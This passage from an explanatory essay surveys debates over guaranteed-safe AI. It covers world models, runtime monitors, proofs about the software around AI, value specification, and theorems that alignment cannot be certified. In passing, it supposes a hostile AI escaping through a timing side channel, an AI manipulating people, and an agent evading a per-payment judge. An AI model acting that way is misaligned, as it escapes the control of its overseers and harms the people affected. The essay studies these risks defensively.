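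Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and replied that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand.

They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem from the AI to the world model.

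Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, later answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. The heater's model only sets limits that the real temperature must stay within, and doesn't predict the temperature itself. This makes it a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. She also argues that the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Martinez Suñe had already made that point to Dickson, who thought advocates were promising a failure rate of zero.

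In case the model is wrong, Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the store warms by 3 degrees in a minute, the monitor can turn the heater off. This works at 40 degrees but not at 48, where the same rise breaks the limit before the monitor can react. One critic, who had attended the workshop that produced the original paper, objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But monitoring is still useful because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. The critic's stronger complaint was that advocates use simple, closed settings to show that the method is feasible, but point to advanced AI to show that it is needed.

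Human behavior is the hardest case to model. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviors. If the set includes every possible reaction to a chatbot's reply, the model is sound, but no reply could be proved harmless. A smaller set may leave out a reaction that a real person would have.

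### Proofs about the software around the model

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to attempts to prove things about the model itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, agrees. In 2024 Gross and colleagues produced proofs about tiny transformers, the kind of network behind language models, doing a toy task. The computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much computation. Dougherty considers this close to a negative result for the whole approach.

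Dougherty dismisses writing alignment into a specification and proving the AI "correct", and would rather prove properties of the ordinary software around it. One goal is to secure programs such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, so that a hostile AI can't break in. Another is to build an interface that lets an AI act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. A verified learning pipeline would also be ordinary software around the AI.

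Dougherty presents these proofs as one imperfect layer of defense among several. A very capable AI might escape through a side channel, such as the timing of a computation, that the specification doesn't mention. For now, the method suits only "pure" functions, which return a result and affect nothing else. Omohundro has described a similar arrangement, in which trusted software checks designs and proofs from an untrusted AI. But according to Dougherty, Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than rely on layers.

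Hatfield-Dodds gives two reasons why verified tools can't replace other safety work. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software on the tasks machine learning does best. He also points out that a system meant only to answer questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers.

### At what level to specify values

Chlipala treats alignment as a specification problem. He compares humans to a complicated old computer system, because evolution never favored values that are easy to formalize. A specification of human values would be long, and its parts would interact. With 20 concerns, a proof might have to cover 190 pairs of them.

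He also questions why the specification should start from individual humans. Living things are organized in layers, and specifications written from the point of view of different layers could have very different results. Telling an AI to find out what people want doesn't solve this problem, since the AI might manipulate people to learn about them faster.

Chlipala suggests looking for a top-level specification that doesn't mention humans. An AI could still build detailed models of people, but these would be internal parts of the system, like the programming language in his layered proofs. But the lightbulb's top-level specification described what its designers wanted, so they could safely ignore the layers below. If people want an AI to treat humans well, they need a separate argument that a specification that doesn't mention humans would lead to that. Chlipala says only that the search is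 worth trying, and accepts that people may not be clever enough to succeed.

### Theorems against certifying alignment

Several recent papers use logic to argue that nobody can certify alignment in general. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a judge exists, meaning a program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. It also assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output and that the judge rejects at least one output. The paper then proves, as a case of Rice's theorem, that no verifier can determine for every AI program whether all its outputs are acceptable. As in Turing's proof about halting, someone could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verifier's result.

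They also explain how to build a system that always satisfies the judge:

1. Run the model, with a limit on the number of steps.
2. Show its output to the judge.
3. Release the output if the judge approves it. Otherwise, release a substitute that the judge is known to accept.

A verifier that approves only programs with this wrapper never approves a bad program. It rejects the contrary AI, which has no wrapper, and the contrary AI then returns an acceptable output. The theorem still holds, because the verifier has rejected a well-behaved program, but the only harm is that the programmer has to add a wrapper. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues say their result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's case for building systems with guarantees from the start.

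*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the work of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave in undecidable ways. Some properties of these systems can still be proved. For example, it may be impossible to prove whether program B, from the argument about equivalence, ever returns 1, but it is easy to prove that it never returns 2.

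In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that limiting systems to finitely many steps makes it possible to check one system at a time, but not all finite systems at once. A developer may need to check only one system, but that system might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change, and concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate.

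This claim is too strong for particular systems. If a system can rewrite its model repeatedly but cannot change the wrapper or the judge, every version satisfies the judge even as the system's behavior keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita includes such shields among the ways to contain an AI, but thinks each sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. The remaining disagreement is about how much a useful system would have to give up.

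Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it certifies only aligned systems.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and each certificate covers all possible inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The combined theorem has four conditions: alignment depends only on the function a system computes, two systems that compute the same function can differ in alignment, the range of inputs is unlimited, and the verifier can evaluate a system on only finitely many inputs.

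The combined theorem assumes that alignment depends only on the function a system computes, and also that two systems with the same function can differ in alignment. No definition of alignment satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous. Agarwal's evidence for the second condition comes largely from cases like CoinRun, where an agent behaves like a well-aligned one on the training levels but differently elsewhere. These cases aren't examples of the second condition, because the two agents compute different functions.

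Parts of the argument don't depend on the contradictory pair. Standard results show that deciding correctly for every network and every input is intractable, and a verifier that only samples a system's behavior can miss a harmful input. But a proof can cover every input. If the last step of a network forces its output to lie between 0 and 1, a verifier that reads the code can confirm this for infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal accepts that real guarantees become possible if developers relax any one of the three properties. Someone certifying a single system can drop the requirement to certify every aligned one.

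*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Agarwal's result among others but notes that such theorems describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, no known method can quickly check simple properties of every ReLU network, but TorchLean checked a classifier with one linear layer almost instantly.

For a system with a wrapper, the hard part is writing the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that examines one output at a time can miss harm that accumulates. If it approves every payment of up to $100, an agent running in a loop can spend $10,000 in 100 payments. A judge that tracked the total would prevent this. But harm can also come from many systems acting together, which Großmann considers a major risk even when each system is aligned. Suppose a thousand trading programs each provably sell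 no more than 1% of their shares in an hour. If they all sell in response to the same news, the price could still collapse, and no judge that checks only one program's trades would detect this.
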